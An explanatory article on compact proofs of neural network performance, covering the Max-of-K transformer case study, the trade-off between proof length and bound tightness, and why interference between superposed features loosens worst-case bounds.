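# Why interference between superposed features makes compact proofs of neural network behaviour hard

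## What is a compact proof, and what is interference?

A compact proof is a proof that a particular trained neural network achieves at least a stated level of performance on a task, and it takes far less computation to check than running the network on every possible input. Interference means that any attempt to read one property of the input from a network's internal representation also picks up traces of other properties. It arises when the network represents more properties than it has dimensions to hold them, which researchers think happens often. The two ideas come from different fields, formal verification and interpretability, but they are connected because a compact proof saves computation by using an explanation of how the network works. Explanations so far leave part of the weights unaccounted for. A valid proof must still bound that part, and interference may well account for much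 of it.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's weights into an algorithm that a person can follow. The paper's test case was a very small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) that outputs the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Because this task is trivial to program, it is a good case for studying how much computation a proof about a network requires.

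### Features, superposition and interference

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, the activation. A list of m numbers is a point in a space of m dimensions. Much interpretability research assumes that a property of the input, such as being written in French or mentioning a dog, corresponds to a direction in that space. A property that a network represents in this way is a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, write the activation h as a weighted sum of feature directions:

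h = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the number aᵢ is the strength of that feature on the present input, zero if the feature is absent. The simplest way to read off feature 1 is to take the inner product of h with w₁, that is, to multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If every direction has length 1, this gives

⟨w₁, h⟩ = a₁ + a₂⟨w₁, w₂⟩ + a₃⟨w₁, w₃⟩ + …

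The first term, a₁, is the one we want. The remaining terms are interference. Each other active feature adds its own strength times the inner product of its direction and w₁. If the directions are perpendicular, these inner products are zero and the interference vanishes. But a space of m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores more than m features has them in superposition, and some of their directions must overlap, meaning that they aren't perpendicular.

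Three features in a plane are enough to show the effect. Shi and colleagues place three directions 120 degrees apart, for instance w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Any two have an inner product of −0.5. The readings are as follows.

| Active features (strength 1 each) | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
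| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, all the interference is negative, and a ReLU (a standard network operation that replaces negative numbers with zero) removes it. The network can therefore store three features in the plane and recover any one of them exactly when it is active alone. When two features are active, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the activation is the zero vector, so no method of reading can distinguish this input from one with no active features. Superposition therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input.

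No arrangement of the directions can avoid this overlap. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m, the largest absolute inner product between two different directions (the coherence of the set) is at least √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))). For three directions in a plane the formula gives 0.5, so the arrangement above is the best possible. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it gives about 0.03. The network for the largest-of-four task has to distinguish 64 numbers in 32 dimensions, so at least two of its number directions, once scaled to length 1, must overlap by about 0.13 or more.

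A neuron that responds to several features does not prove superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions also produces such neurons while the directions stay perpendicular. Superposition requires the feature directions themselves to overlap. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which features count as superposed only if some decoder also recovers them to a stated accuracy. Overlap and recovery are easy to check in a toy model, where researchers can inspect the directions, but in a trained network they must first estimate the directions and may get them wrong.

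### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Take a trained network M, a distribution D of inputs t with their correct answers l, and a score f that grades an answer. The theorem that Gross and colleagues set out to prove always has the same form:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

E is the average over D, so the claim is that the network's expected score is at least b. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the accuracy. In the running example, D makes every sequence of four numbers equally likely, and the theorem is that the network correctly names the largest number for at least a fraction b of these sequences. Any other score also works if it can be specified formally.

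The proof relies on a computation, C, and a mathematical argument, Q. C takes a network's weights and returns a number. Q shows that, for every network M′ of the given architecture, C(M′) is at most the true expected score of M′. Running C on the actual weights gives b, so by Q the network's true expected score is at least b. The complete proof consists of Q and a step-by-step record of that run.

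Q covers every network of the architecture, including networks that work quite differently from the one being explained. The explanation only guides the choice of C, so a mistaken explanation leads to a low b, never to a false theorem. This is why the method can also be used to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a paper on what makes an interpretation of a network good, describes a verifier program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on performance, with a better explanation allowing a tighter bound with less computation.

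The chain has one gap because Q concerns networks that compute with real numbers, while computers round. Closing it would require bounding the rounding error in both C and the network. Gross and colleagues think existing techniques can do this, but they leave it for later work.

### What counts as length

Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the computation needed to run C. They ignore Q because it is short compared with the weights of even a modest network, which the record of running C has to deal with. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the method, gives the equation "Length of proof = cost of running computation". The computation is measured both by the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications, and by how fast that number grows as the network and its inputs get larger.

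Only the time needed to check a proof counts, not the time spent finding it, because the reader only has to check it. Factoring a large number may take years, for example, but multiplying the factors back together takes an instant. Several of the proofs by Gross and colleagues use a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple pieces ordered by size. They count only the work of verifying that the pieces are of the right kind and multiply back to the original matrix. Some of their proofs also need a table of gaps, which sets how far below the largest number the others must be before C treats them as safely small. Finding good gaps takes a slow search, but the theorem holds for any table, so a bad one lowers the bound without making it false.

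Ordinary network verification makes the same distinction. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), a survey of where verifiers fall short, describes them as complex programs and recommends that they produce a certificate that a relatively simple checker can confirm.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) note in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* that such certificates also tend to be extremely large. Their best minimization algorithm cut proof size by 37 to 82 percent and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but added 7 to 20 percent to the time the verifier took to find the proof.

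Leaving out the search and the work of reverse-engineering the network makes the method look more efficient than it is. A short proof may have taken a great deal of work to find, which would matter to anyone who wanted to certify a new network every month. It helps somewhat that Gross and colleagues could apply the same proof strategies to 151 networks they had trained from different random starting points.

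### Brute force and the trivial bound

Every proof of this kind lies between two extremes. At one extreme is the brute-force proof, in which C runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. The argument Q is then almost trivial, because C returns the accuracy by definition. The bound is exact, but the proof is as long as it could reasonably be. At the other extreme, C ignores the weights and returns 0. This bound takes no computation to check, but it is vacuous, because every network has an accuracy of at least 0%.

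Tightness measures where a proof falls between the trivial proof and the brute-force one. It is the proved bound divided by the true score, so if a network is right 99.9% of the time and its proved accuracy is 50%, the bound has a tightness of about 0.5. Reaching that tightness requires no understanding of the network, because running it on half the inputs and counting the other half as wrong gives a valid bound near 50% with half the compute of brute force. The Topos Institute slides show this trade-off as a straight line from the trivial proof to the brute-force one. An explanation is useful only if it leads to a proof above that line, with a tighter bound for the same compute.

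Consider a network that picks the largest number from a list. For four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and checking them all by brute force is feasible. Gross and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly 2⁴⁷ FLOPs. For twenty numbers, there are 64²⁰ inputs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁶, and checking a billion per second would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years. The estimate for the full proof is 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Checking even a millionth of the inputs would be infeasible. Yet one of the shorter proofs took less than two minutes on the twenty-number task and gave a bound that was far from vacuous.

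Testing a network on ten thousand random inputs would give its accuracy to within a percentage point or so. If average accuracy on a known distribution is all that anyone wants, sampling is a reasonable alternative to a proof, and Gross and colleagues used it to estimate the true accuracy where brute force was out of reach. A proof gives certainty instead of high confidence, which may or may not be worth the effort. Unlike a random sample, their proofs also give a bound for any other distribution over the same inputs, even one that an adversary has chosen, because they divide the inputs into groups and bound the score on each group. That bound may be poor if the new distribution puts more weight on groups where the proof's bounds are weak.

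### Pessimal ablation

The shorter proofs save work by treating part of the network as explained and the rest as a residual to bound. Interpretability researchers have long tested explanations in a similar way, by ablation. They replace the part of the network that is unimportant according to the explanation and check whether the network still performs well. In zero ablation they set that part to zero, in mean ablation to its average over many inputs, and in resampling ablation to its value on another input picked at random. Passing one of these tests shows only that the network still performs well under that kind of replacement, on the inputs tested.

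A proof must allow for the worst effect the unexplained part of the network could have. Gross and colleagues describe this as a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained part to whatever values would hurt performance most. If the network still answers correctly, it also answers correctly with its real values, since they cannot hurt performance more.

Suppose the explained part of the network puts the right answer 5 points ahead of the next-highest answer, and C can prove that the unexplained part shifts this lead by at most 2 points. The right answer then wins whatever the unexplained part does, so C may count the input as correct. If C can only prove a limit of 6 points, it must count the input as wrong, even if the actual shift is 0.1, because the limit is too loose. Computing the exact shift for each input would solve this, but it would mean returning to brute force.

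For the same reason, C cannot carry out a separate ablation for every input. It has to work on groups, checking a few hard cases chosen so that success on them implies success on the whole group. Such a check is easy to design for an attention head, the component of a transformer that mixes information from different positions. The head's output is a weighted average, which never exceeds its largest input, so checking the extreme values covers every possible weighting. But one possible weighting gives no weight to the largest number in the sequence. The network would then get the answer wrong, so the bound drops to 0%. Gross and colleagues had to narrow the range of weightings towards those the network can produce while keeping the extremes easy to compute, and much of the skill in writing a compact proof lies in steps like this.

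Interference is hard to handle with worst-case reasoning. In the earlier example of 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, suppose that 100 unwanted features are active at strength 1, and each overlaps by 0.03 with the direction being read. If the signs of the overlaps are effectively random, the unwanted terms mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 0.3, compared with a wanted term of 1. If all the signs agree, the sum is 3, three times the wanted term. Unless the proof can rule out agreement with little computation, the bound has to allow for it, and Gross and colleagues found that such worst-case allowances can grow quickly as errors pass from one component to the next.

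### How this differs from ordinary network verification

Most formal verification of neural networks certifies local robustness. Given one image that a network classifies correctly, a verifier might prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size alters the classification. The certificate covers only a small region around that image. These verifiers generally work from the network's architecture, without an account of what its weights have learned to do. Another line of work proves bounds on how well networks generalise to new data, but those bounds are usually statistical and concern a training procedure, whereas a compact proof concerns a specific trained network.

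A compact proof makes a global claim about the average over all inputs, and it can be short only if someone has first worked out the algorithm from the weights. Such a proof can't replace local certificates, which each cover one image, nor can they replace it. A global bound of 95% doesn't show whether a given input is among the 5% with no guarantee, and any number of local certificates may leave nearly all of the input space uncovered.

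## What happened when researchers shortened the proof for a small transformer?

Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. For networks that pick the largest of four numbers, Gross and colleagues proved an average accuracy of 99.92% by brute force. A proof that took about four million times less computation gave a bound of 95.3%, and the most compressed proof gave 28.3%. The networks were the same each time, and the shorter proofs used more of what the researchers knew about them. Most of the drop came at two steps, when the researchers stopped checking every combination of three numbers and when they stopped multiplying out a few small matrices, even though they already understood the product well.

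### The network and its algorithm

Gross and colleagues call this task Max-of-K, and each number in a sequence is a token. They chose four tokens because brute force becomes infeasible for longer sequences. Each network has one layer with a single attention head, without the neurons that normally follow attention in a transformer. It represents each token as a list of 32 values. The researchers trained each of the 151 networks on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences.

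A network this simple splits exactly into separate paths from input to output. Leaving aside some small effects of position, its output for the tokens t₁ to t₄ is

scores = w₁·OV(t₁) + w₂·OV(t₂) + w₃·OV(t₃) + w₄·OV(t₄) + D(t₄)

This is a list of 64 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network gives the answer with the highest score. The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1 and measure how much the head attends to each token from the last position, where the network produces its answer.

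The QK circuit, named after the head's query and key matrices, sets these weights. It gives each token a raw attention score based on that token and the final token. A softmax then exponentiates the raw scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The OV circuit, named after the output and value matrices, determines what a token adds to the 64 output scores when the head attends to it. The direct path, D, carries the final token to the output without passing through the head. Each of the three is a 64 by 64 table of numbers, computed by multiplying the learned matrices along that path.

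The tables show that the model follows a simple algorithm, attending to the largest token and copying it. In the QK table, the raw score rises by about 1.24 each time the attended token increases by 1, almost regardless of the last token. After exponentiation, each such increase multiplies the attention by about 3.4. For the sequence 17, 42, 40, 5, this puts roughly 92% of the attention on 42, 8% on 40 and almost none on the other two. If 41 replaces 40, then 42 gets about 77% and 41 gets about 23%.

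In the OV table, the entry that raises a token's own score is on average 22 points above the other entries in its row, so attending to 42 produces the answer 42. Copying fails for tokens below about 7, where some other answer scores higher, but all four tokens are that small in only about one sequence in 7,000. The direct path's entries are only around 2.5 in size. Position matters even less, since average accuracy moved from 99.92% to 99.93% when the researchers set the positional part of the QK circuit to zero.

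### From brute force to a cubic proof

In a 2025 podcast interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross told Filan that he found the proofs by choosing a length first. For example, he might decide that the length should grow no faster than the square of the vocabulary size. That limited the number of cases he could consider, and he then went through the network part by part to see how much of its variation he could capture within the limit.

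In the table of main results, v is the number of possible tokens (64), d is the width of the network (32) and k is the length of the sequence (4). Each bound is an average over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Cost grows as | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
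| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 2¹² | 67.5% |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 63.3% |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | v²k² + vd² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 61.0% |
| Quadratic QK | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 31.6% |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 28.3% |

Brute force assumes nothing about the network, while the cubic proof uses the split into paths and the observation that token order hardly matters. The cubic proof checks only pure sequences, which contain at most three different tokens: the largest, the last and one other.

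In the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30, the largest token is 50 and the last is 30. Replacing 10 and 20 with two copies of either one gives the pure sequences 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30. If position had no effect, any wrong answer's lead over 50 in the original sequence would be a weighted average of its leads in the two pure ones. An average can't exceed the larger of the two values, so if the network answers 50 on both pure sequences, it would also answer 50 on the original. To allow for position, the proof assumes the least favourable order of the tokens.

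The computation can now count correct sequences in bulk. For each choice of largest token, last token and number of other tokens, it finds the values of the third token that pass the check. Every sequence whose other tokens all come from these values counts as correct. The number of cases is on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The network also no longer has to run from scratch on each case, because the computation looks up most quantities in the tables.

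The 4.6 points are lost because the checks assume a worse case than any real sequence can produce. For instance, the computation finds the wrong answer that the direct path favours most, separately finds the wrong answer that each attended token favours most, and adds these worst-case effects together even if the answers differ.

### Below cubic

A proof whose computation grows with v² can't cover every combination of three tokens. Gross and colleagues built 100 such proofs by combining ten ways of bounding the error in the attention scores with five ways of handling the direct path, each with and without an averaging trick. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102 strategies.

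All of the sub-cubic proofs treat tokens well below the largest one as a single group. The researchers justified this with measurements on the one network they studied most closely. When the head attends to the largest token, the right answer typically leads every other answer by at least 7 points. A smaller token can typically push a wrong answer ahead by as much as 43 points if it gets all the attention. A token one step below the largest gets about a third as much attention, and a third of 43 is still enough to overturn a lead of 7. The push shrinks to about 1 point three steps below the largest token and to 0.3 four steps below. The exact identity of a smaller token therefore matters only when it is close to the largest. The table of gaps, which sets how close is too close, mostly contains values from 1 to 5. About 6.9% of sequences fall inside the gaps, and the proof has to count them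 all as wrong.

The sub-cubic proofs also save computation by taking worst cases separately. The cubic proof adds the direct path's contribution for the actual last token to the contribution of the largest token. A sub-cubic proof first finds the worst contribution that any last token could make, then adds it to the contribution of each possible largest token. This takes less computation because the proof doesn't have to check each pair of tokens, but it also allows combinations that can't occur.

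The "mean+diff" trick removes much of this waste. Suppose we want the smallest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but can look at only two of the three variables at a time. We could minimise f and g separately and add the results, but the two minima may use different values of y. For example, suppose f is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, while g is within 0.1 of −10 when y = 1 and within 0.1 of 0 when y = 2. The sum never falls below −0.1, but the separate minima are 0 and −10.1, which gives a bound of −10.1. The trick is to average g over z, which gives −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, then subtract that average from g and add it to f. The minimum of the new f is 0 and the minimum of what remains of g is −0.1, so the bound is now −0.1, which is exact.

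This trick works when a quantity varies strongly with one variable and only slightly with another. In these networks, the attention to the largest token and the direct path's contribution vary little with the last token. A proof can therefore use averages over all last tokens for its main calculation and bound only the small deviations from them. The trick raises the sub-cubic proof's bound from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same number of operations.

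### The attention scores

The sub-cubic proof still multiplies four matrices together to get the QK table. This table is close to rank one, meaning that its rows are nearly multiples of a single row. Its largest singular value is about 7,800, and the second is about 13. So 128 numbers, 64 for the last token and 64 for the attended token, describe its 4,096 entries almost completely. The rows are also nearly equal, since the last token has little effect, and their entries increase with the size of the attended token.

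A proof can use this description only if it also bounds what the description leaves out. Gross and colleagues did so by splitting the four matrices themselves. They separated the two largest pieces from each of the two outer matrices, which hold the tokens' embeddings (their lists of 32 values), and the largest piece from each of the query and key matrices. This left a remainder of each matrix. Multiplying out the pieces and remainders gives 36 products. In 35 of them, at least one factor is a simple piece, so computing the exact result takes little computation. The error term is the other product, which multiplies the four remainders together. Adding the same amount to every raw attention score leaves the softmax unchanged, so the proof only needs to bound how far two entries in the same row of the error term can differ.

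For the network they studied most closely, the true error is 1.85. One step in token size corresponds to about 6.9 on the same scale, so the error is about a quarter of a step and could hardly ever make the head attend more to a smaller token than to a larger one. But computing the true error requires the full multiplication, which the proof was supposed to avoid. The methods that need less computation gave the following bounds.

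| Method | Bound on the difference | In steps of token size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all four leftovers (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row diff, after multiplying some of them | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Frobenius norm of the product | 17 | 2.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four leftovers | 43 | 6 |
| Max row diff, with no multiplication | 97 | 14 |
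| Frobenius norms of the four leftovers | 2,732 | 400 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes very little computation, but multiplying the norms of the four leftover matrices gave the researchers a bound equivalent to about 400 steps, which is useless because tokens range over only 63 steps.

The "max row diff" trick does much better. For a product of two matrices A and B, it uses the inequality

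largest difference within a row of AB ≤ maximum over rows r of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| × (largest difference within row k of B)

Multiplying a 64-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-64 one takes 131,072 multiplications, while the right-hand side needs only about 4,000 steps, in proportion to the number of entries. The absolute values make the bound loose. If A is the single row (1, −1) and both rows of B are (2, 0), the two contributions cancel and the product is (0, 0), whose entries differ by 0. The trick still gives a bound of 2 + 2 = 4.

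The low-rank QK proof first multiplies the four leftovers down to two matrices and then applies the trick once. Its error bound is 7.94, or 5.67 with two pieces taken from every matrix, which is near one step of token size. The proved accuracy is 67.5%, close to the 70.2% of the sub-cubic proof. The quadratic QK proof applies the trick repeatedly along the chain without ever multiplying the leftovers. The error bound rises to 97, and the proved accuracy drops to 31.6%. With an error that large, the proof can no longer rule out that the head prefers a token to one that is 13 steps larger, even though the head's behaviour has not changed.

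Using singular values alone, without the max row diff trick, lowers the low-rank QK bound from 67.5% to 28.4%. The low-rank direct path bound falls much further, from 63.3% to about 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Those are presumably sequences in which all four tokens are the same, since the computation handles that case separately.

### What the shorter proofs saved

The cubic proof saved a great deal of computation, but the later steps saved almost none, at least at this size. All the proofs below cubic take between 2²¹ and 2²² operations, and low-rank QK takes slightly more than the sub-cubic proof it was meant to shorten. With 64 tokens and 32 dimensions, vd² is half of v²d, and the fixed amount of computation in the rest of the proof obscures the difference.

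The saving would appear only in larger networks. Multiplying out the QK table takes on the order of v²d operations, and the repeated max row diff trick takes on the order of vd, so the ratio between them grows with the vocabulary and would be about 50,000 for a language model with 50,000 tokens. The quadratic QK proof is therefore a useful test of whether someone can verify an attention circuit with effort proportional to its number of parameters. They can, but the bound falls by more than half. A bound of 31.6% is still far from vacuous, because using 2²¹ operations to run the network would cover only a negligible fraction of the sequences.

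It is easier to see what the proofs are useful for when the sequences are longer. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, most of them to find the largest of five, ten or twenty tokens from the same range, and applied the same proof strategies to them.

| Tokens in the sequence | Brute force, FLOPs | Cubic proof, FLOPs | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound | Quadratic QK bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
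| 4 | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% | 31.6% |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% | 39.2% |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% | 32.2% |

Going from four tokens to twenty vastly increases the number of operations brute force needs, while the cubic proof needs only about sixteen times as many and its bound falls by seven points. The strategies therefore still work well when the number of inputs grows enormously. These results don't show whether the strategies would work on a deeper network, since all of these networks have one layer and one head.

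### Length, understanding and faithfulness

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether a shorter proof requires a better understanding of the network. To measure understanding, they introduced unexplained dimensionality, the number of free parameters someone would still have to determine by observation if the proof's structural assumptions were correct. They added this up over the parts of the network that the proof treats as black boxes. A black box that takes one of 64 tokens and returns two numbers contributes 128 dimensions. Brute force treats the whole network as one black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 output scores, which gives 2³⁰. The cubic proof leaves 2¹⁴ dimensions unexplained, roughly the number of entries in the tables for the separate paths.

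Across all the strategies, proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. The researchers call this correlation suggestive, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Most of the correlation comes from the large differences between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs. Among the sub-cubic proofs, the unexplained dimensions and operation counts hardly vary, and the proof that compresses both QK and the direct path the most has more unexplained dimensions than the one that compresses only QK. The measure is also close to proof length by construction, because it counts the entries a proof has to enumerate by brute force, and enumerating entries accounts for most of a proof's length.

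The evidence on faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, is more independent. All the networks have a QK table close to rank one, but some are closer than others. The ratio between the first and second singular values measures this closeness, and it averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130. If faithfulness matters, the same proof strategy should give a tighter bound on networks with a higher ratio, and it did. For one group of proofs that bound the attention error through singular values, a straight-line fit shows that the bound, as a percentage of the true accuracy, rises by about 2.6 points for each standard deviation increase in the ratio. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound between networks, but only 22% for sequences of twenty tokens.

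Within one type of proof, a more accurate explanation of the network gives a better bound. But across the types in the table of results, the proofs that use the most of the explanation have the worst bounds, because they also compress the network more, and compression loses information unless the network fits the explanation exactly. Gross and colleagues describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined.

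The researchers learned a few things about the networks from the proofs. For example, replacing each row of the direct path's table with the average row barely changed the bound, which shows that the direct path hardly depends on the last token. However, they concede that none of the proofs led to a qualitatively new insight. They first found the explanation with ordinary interpretability methods, then tested how much of it they could use in the proofs.

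### The copying circuit, and the share of the error terms

Every proof in the study except brute force, which only runs the network, multiplies out the full OV table. This is why the complexity of every subcubic proof includes a v²d term, however little computation the proof uses for the rest of the network. The max row diff trick bounds how much the remainder can vary, which is enough for a QK circuit with one dominant piece. Gross and colleagues could not see how to apply it to the OV circuit, and thought they would need a more sophisticated way of checking extreme cases.

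The researchers link the difficulty to a gap in their understanding of how the weights make the OV circuit copy tokens, although the table shows that it does. The table has to make 64 answers stand out, each in its own row, while everything passes through only 32 dimensions. No single piece of the matrix can do that. The description "it copies" lets them predict the result of the multiplication, but it doesn't give them a way to confirm that result with less computation.

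Filan asked Gross how much of a proof deals with error terms and how much with the core account of what the network does. He was asking about the Max-of-K networks and a second family of toy networks, which multiply elements of a mathematical group. Gross answered, "Essentially all of it is dealing with annoying error terms." He explained that the first step is to write down an idealised model and calculate how much error it can tolerate before the answer changes. This takes extremely little computation, because the idealised model has far fewer parameters than the network. Showing that the real network stays within that margin takes about as much computation as running the network several times.

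His answer is a judgement about the work rather than a measured share, and he said the description fits the group networks especially well. It also fits the QK circuit of the Max-of-K networks, where the explained part reduces to 128 numbers and the difference between a bound of 67.5% and one of 31.6% depends entirely on how the proof handles the unexplained part. His division is harder to apply to the OV circuit, because the proof computes that whole table without separating an idealised part from an error.

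## Why do small errors add up to a useless bound?

Small errors usually cancel, but a proof can rely on the cancellation only if it computes how the errors combine. Otherwise it must use the triangle inequality, |a + b| ≤ |a| + |b|, which holds for any numbers but is exact only when their signs agree. For n errors of equal size and random sign, the inequality overstates the typical sum by a factor of √n. In a network, these factors multiply from one matrix to the next.

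### Four leftover matrices

In the Max-of-K networks, the error in the attention scores is a product of four leftover matrices whose entries look random. A simplified version is easy to work out by hand. Let A be a 64 by 32 matrix, B and C 32 by 32, and D 32 by 64, and let every entry be either e or −e, with the sign chosen at random. One entry of the product is

(ABCD)ᵢⱼ = Σ Aᵢₖ Bₖₗ Cₗₘ Dₘⱼ

where k, l and m each run from 1 to 32. The sum has 32³ = 32,768 terms, and each has size e⁴. Any two of them differ in at least one randomly signed factor, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add. The typical size of the entry is therefore √32,768 × e⁴, or about 181e⁴. With d for the inner dimension, this is e⁴d^1.5.

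A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to rely on the triangle inequality, which gives a bound of e⁴d³ = 32,768e⁴. That is d^1.5 ≈ 181 times the typical value. Frobenius norms give the same bound, because a row of A and a column of D each have length e√d, B and C each have Frobenius norm ed, and the product of these four is e⁴d³.

The gap grows by a factor of about √32 ≈ 5.7 for each multiplication the proof avoids. If the proof computes ABC exactly and bounds only the last product, the gap is about 5.7. It is about 32 if the proof avoids two multiplications and 181 if it avoids all three.

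Spectral norms are tighter. The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. For a random 32 by 32 matrix of this kind it is about 2e√32 = 11.3e, compared with a Frobenius norm of 32e. The bound on an entry of the product becomes

5.66e × 11.3e × 11.3e × 5.66e ≈ 4,096e⁴

which is about 23 times the typical value. But certifying a spectral norm takes on the order of d³ operations, about as much as multiplying B by C outright. Gross and colleagues know of no better general bound on it than the Frobenius norm that a checker can verify in strictly less time than a full singular value decomposition takes.

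Some of the gap is unavoidable because a proof has to cover the largest entry of the product. The largest of the 4,096 entries is roughly four times the typical one, so even a perfect bound would be around 700e⁴.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the trained weights behave like random signs to a good approximation. In the random model, the product of the four Frobenius norms should exceed the Frobenius norm of the product by the same factor of 181. In this network, the two values are 1,932 and about 12, a ratio of about 160. When they replaced the leftover entries with random values of the same spread, the largest difference within a row of the product averaged 1.31, compared with 1.85 for the real weights.

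### Reading one feature among 100,000

Suppose a network stores 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, each as a random vector of length 1. If 20 features are active at strength 1 on a given input, reading any one of them gives the signal, 1, plus its overlaps with the other 19.

Two random unit directions in d dimensions have an inner product of typical size 1/√d, which is about 0.032 for d = 1,000. Nineteen of these with random signs add up to about √(19/1,000) ≈ 0.14. The signal is about seven times larger, so the reading is usually good. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that interference on one readout is of order √(k/d) when k features are active.

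Some sets of active features cause much more interference. Of the other 99,999 directions, the 19 most opposed to our feature's direction have an average overlap of about −0.12, nearly four times the typical size. If exactly those 19 features are active alongside ours, the interference is −2.3 and our feature's readout is −1.3, even though the feature is present.

Coherence, the size of the largest overlap between any two directions, gives a looser bound. It is about 0.2 across about five billion pairs, so nineteen overlaps can contribute at most 19 × 0.2 = 3.8. A proof that uses only the fact that the directions have length 1 must allow for overlaps as large as 1, which gives a bound of 19.

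| Allowance for interference | Size (signal = 1) | Multiplications needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, if directions are random | 0.14 | none, but this is an assumption |
| True worst set for one feature | 2.3 | 10⁸ |
| True worst sets for all features | about 2.3 each | 5 × 10¹² |
| Coherence × 19 | 3.8 | 5 × 10¹² |
| Length of directions only | 19 | 10⁸ |

Each inner product takes 1,000 multiplications, so checking every pair takes 5 × 10¹². The dictionary (the list of feature directions) contains only 10⁸ numbers, so checking all pairs takes about 50,000 times as long as reading it once. This factor is half the number of features, so it grows with the dictionary. The coherence bound also makes poor use of the computation, because a checker that has all the overlaps can pick out the worst 19 for each feature with little extra work and lower the bound from 3.8 to 2.3. Coherence is worth using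 mainly when someone already knows it, for example because they designed the directions.

Widening the space would reduce interference, but only as 1/√d. A cut-off halfway between 0 and 1 would need around 22,000 dimensions to separate active from inactive features for essentially every active set. Proving this from coherence would take around 60,000 dimensions, and the network would then be storing fewer than two features per dimension. Shi and colleagues report the corresponding theoretical result that a single linear map needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features to recover every combination of them. Decoders that search for the sparsest explanation of an activation can work with a nearly linear width. So in the bad case above, the failure may lie in the readout, and the activation may still determine which features are active.

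The typical figure of 0.14 describes only one readout. On the same input the network may read all 99,980 inactive features, and the largest interference among that many is about 0.6. Li and colleagues show that such extremes grow in proportion to √(2 log m) for m features. A cut-off of 0.5 would report around 20 absent features as present on a typical input. A cut-off near 0.7 would get every feature right on most inputs, but only by a small margin.

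Adding up error probabilities can be wasteful in the same way as adding up errors. Li and colleagues study a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features. When the number of active features grows slowly enough compared with the total, making the expected number of wrong outputs vanish takes twice the width needed to make every output right with high probability. The outputs share the same feature readings, so an unlucky input produces many errors at once. A sum of probabilities counts each of those errors separately, even though they come from a single rare event.

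### Pessimism about weights and pessimism about inputs

The two examples differ in what the proof is pessimistic about. In the matrix example, the product ABCD is a fixed table of numbers, the same for every input, and its entries never reach 32,768e⁴. The proof allows for that value only because it bounds the product without computing it. This is pessimism about weights, and all of it is slack that more computation or a better argument would remove without changing the theorem.

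An interference of −2.3, by contrast, does occur when the wrong 19 features are active, so it is impossible to prove that the feature reads correctly on every input. Computation on the weights cannot remove this pessimism about inputs, and an attacker might search for such an input. In the readout example, the step from 3.8 to 2.3 removes pessimism about weights, while the step from 2.3 to 0.14 replaces the worst input with a typical one.

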